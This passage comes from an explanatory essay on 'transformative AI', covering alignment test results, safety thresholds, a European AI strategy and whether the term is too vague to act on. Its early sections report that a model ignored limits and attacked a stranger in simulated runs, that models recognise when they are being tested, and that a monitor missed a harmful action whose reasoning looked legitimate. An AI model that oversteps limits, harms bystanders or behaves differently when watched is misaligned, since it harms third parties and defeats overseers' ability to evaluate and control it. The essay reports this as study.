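| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% |

The newer Claude models had low rates, but they also suspected much more often than Mythos 5 that their alignment was being tested. Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement came from better values and how much from better recognition of tests. GPT-6 Astra raises the opposite difficulty. In 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that its tool results were fabricated, so it might behave better, or at least differently, when it believed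 the consequences were real.

The most serious problem with using present models as stand-ins for transformative AI is that they can recognise when they are being tested, and this problem will probably get worse. A transformative system would presumably be at least as good at recognising a test as the models of 2026, so researchers would learn very little from a clean result about how it behaves outside tests.

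Failures are more informative than successes. If a model attacks a stranger in a test, developers know that their training methods can produce a system that does this. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend taking such failures seriously even when the model's reasoning includes a claim that its surroundings are simulated, partly because Mythos 5 described a real person as simulated. OpenAI found similar reasoning in 0.76% of its internal agent use, which involved real work.

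Researchers still can't simply extrapolate the results to stronger systems. Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 mostly gave practical obstacles as their reason for not completing an attack, which suggests that more capable versions might attack more often. However, in a separate analysis of cheating on cyber tests, UK AISI found no clear trend with capability and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. The two findings are compatible because more ability removes obstacles, while training affects whether a model tries at all.

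The incident also only partly supports Carlsmith's argument. Mythos 5 ignored limits and harmed a stranger's interests as a means to an end, which is the general pattern he worried about. But the AISI researchers thought it was probably trying to finish the assigned exercise, and they found no sign that it was seeking lasting power over anyone.

### Writing rules before the effects appear

Safety policies usually set capability thresholds, because a rule that applied only after AI had transformed society would come too late. Developers can test whether a system meets a threshold before releasing it, and meeting one triggers duties such as stronger security or outside review.

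Even a test of ability can be too slow. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks. At the recent pace, the length of tasks that agents can finish grows by about 60% in that time. A company that waits for firm evidence before acting could have already replaced the tested model by the time the evidence arrives.

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for AI-accelerated progress that applies if the company either observes a sufficient speed-up or expects one. Anthropic announced in an amended securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. It based the decision on its overall rate of progress and on "what we expect from future models" rather than on what it had observed from current ones, although METR had reported a marked acceleration five days earlier.

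Acting on expectation gives the company time to prepare, but it makes the threshold harder for anyone else to check, because people who agree on every test score can still disagree about what next year's models will do. The company also faces the consequences of its own forecast, so it may be tempted to delay declaring the threshold met. Anthropic declared it met before it had to, but this may be only weak evidence against that worry, because the announcement came in a document for investors, many of whom would regard faster progress as good news.

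Outside assessments are the natural remedy, but they help only as far as assessors can publish their evidence, and Anthropic redacted much of METR's. This is a reason to give assessors better access rather than to wait until the effects of AI make the answer clear.

Capability thresholds also don't cover how a system uses its abilities. AISI was testing Mythos 5's capabilities when it discovered something about how the model would behave. Two models with the same hacking skill might pass the same threshold even if one attacks strangers in 60% of simulated runs and the other in almost none. Rules based on capability therefore need to be combined with tests of behaviour, which have the difficulties described above, and with monitoring that doesn't rely on the model's account of itself. Järviniemi and colleagues note that in a separate incident at Anthropic, the company's monitoring system would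 probably have missed a harmful action because the model's reasoning made it look legitimate.

Governments also use the term for planning. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by independent experts without funding or direction from any company, government or EU institution, treats transformative AI as a future state of the world that Europe should prepare for. Its central recommendation is that Europe guarantee its access to frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems available at a given time. Europe could secure access to foreign systems or build its own. The strategy covers both but concentrates on foreign systems, because a successful European project would be extremely expensive. It also aims to strengthen Europe's economy, protect people from shocks and make public institutions more robust.

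The experts left many subjects out of scope, including military AI, the distribution of economic gains, the environment, child safety and ways to encourage the adoption of AI, though they called these important and urgent. Some of the omissions are awkward for a strategy about transformation. Karnofsky named autonomous weapons as one way AI could be transformative, and how quickly firms adopt AI may determine whether Europe's economy changes much. Officials who use the strategy as a checklist could easily neglect what it omits, including harms that people already face.

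### Whether the term is too vague to act on

Definitions of transformative AI range from AI with an effect like electricity's to machines that do every job better than people. A term this broad may be hard to base decisions on, so it is useful to check whether a decision would change under a different definition.

Safety and policy work often doesn't depend on how transformative AI is defined. A researcher trying to stop agents from attacking strangers would run the same experiments whether transformation meant growth of 8% a year or 30%. Carlsmith's argument works without the term. Europe would have reason to want reliable access to the best AI even if AI's effects were no larger than electricity's.

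The definition matters more when a funder divides a budget, because two funders who both use the term and agree on every probability could still make very different grants if they define it differently. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of an effect at least as large as electricity's by 2040 at 70%, and the chance of one at least as large as agriculture's at half that. A fund that uses the electricity threshold would sensibly spend a good deal on job losses and retraining, while one that uses the agriculture threshold has more reason to concentrate on catastrophes.

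The objection is strongest when the term is used in something people have to enforce or schedule. A laboratory can reasonably hope to finish its work "before transformative AI is built", but it can't plan around a date that nobody will recognise when it arrives. "Before a model can do our research without us" would be a better deadline, because the laboratory could test for it. Contracts have the same problem. If Europe negotiated a right to use American models "once AI becomes transformative", its suppliers could dispute for years whether it had.
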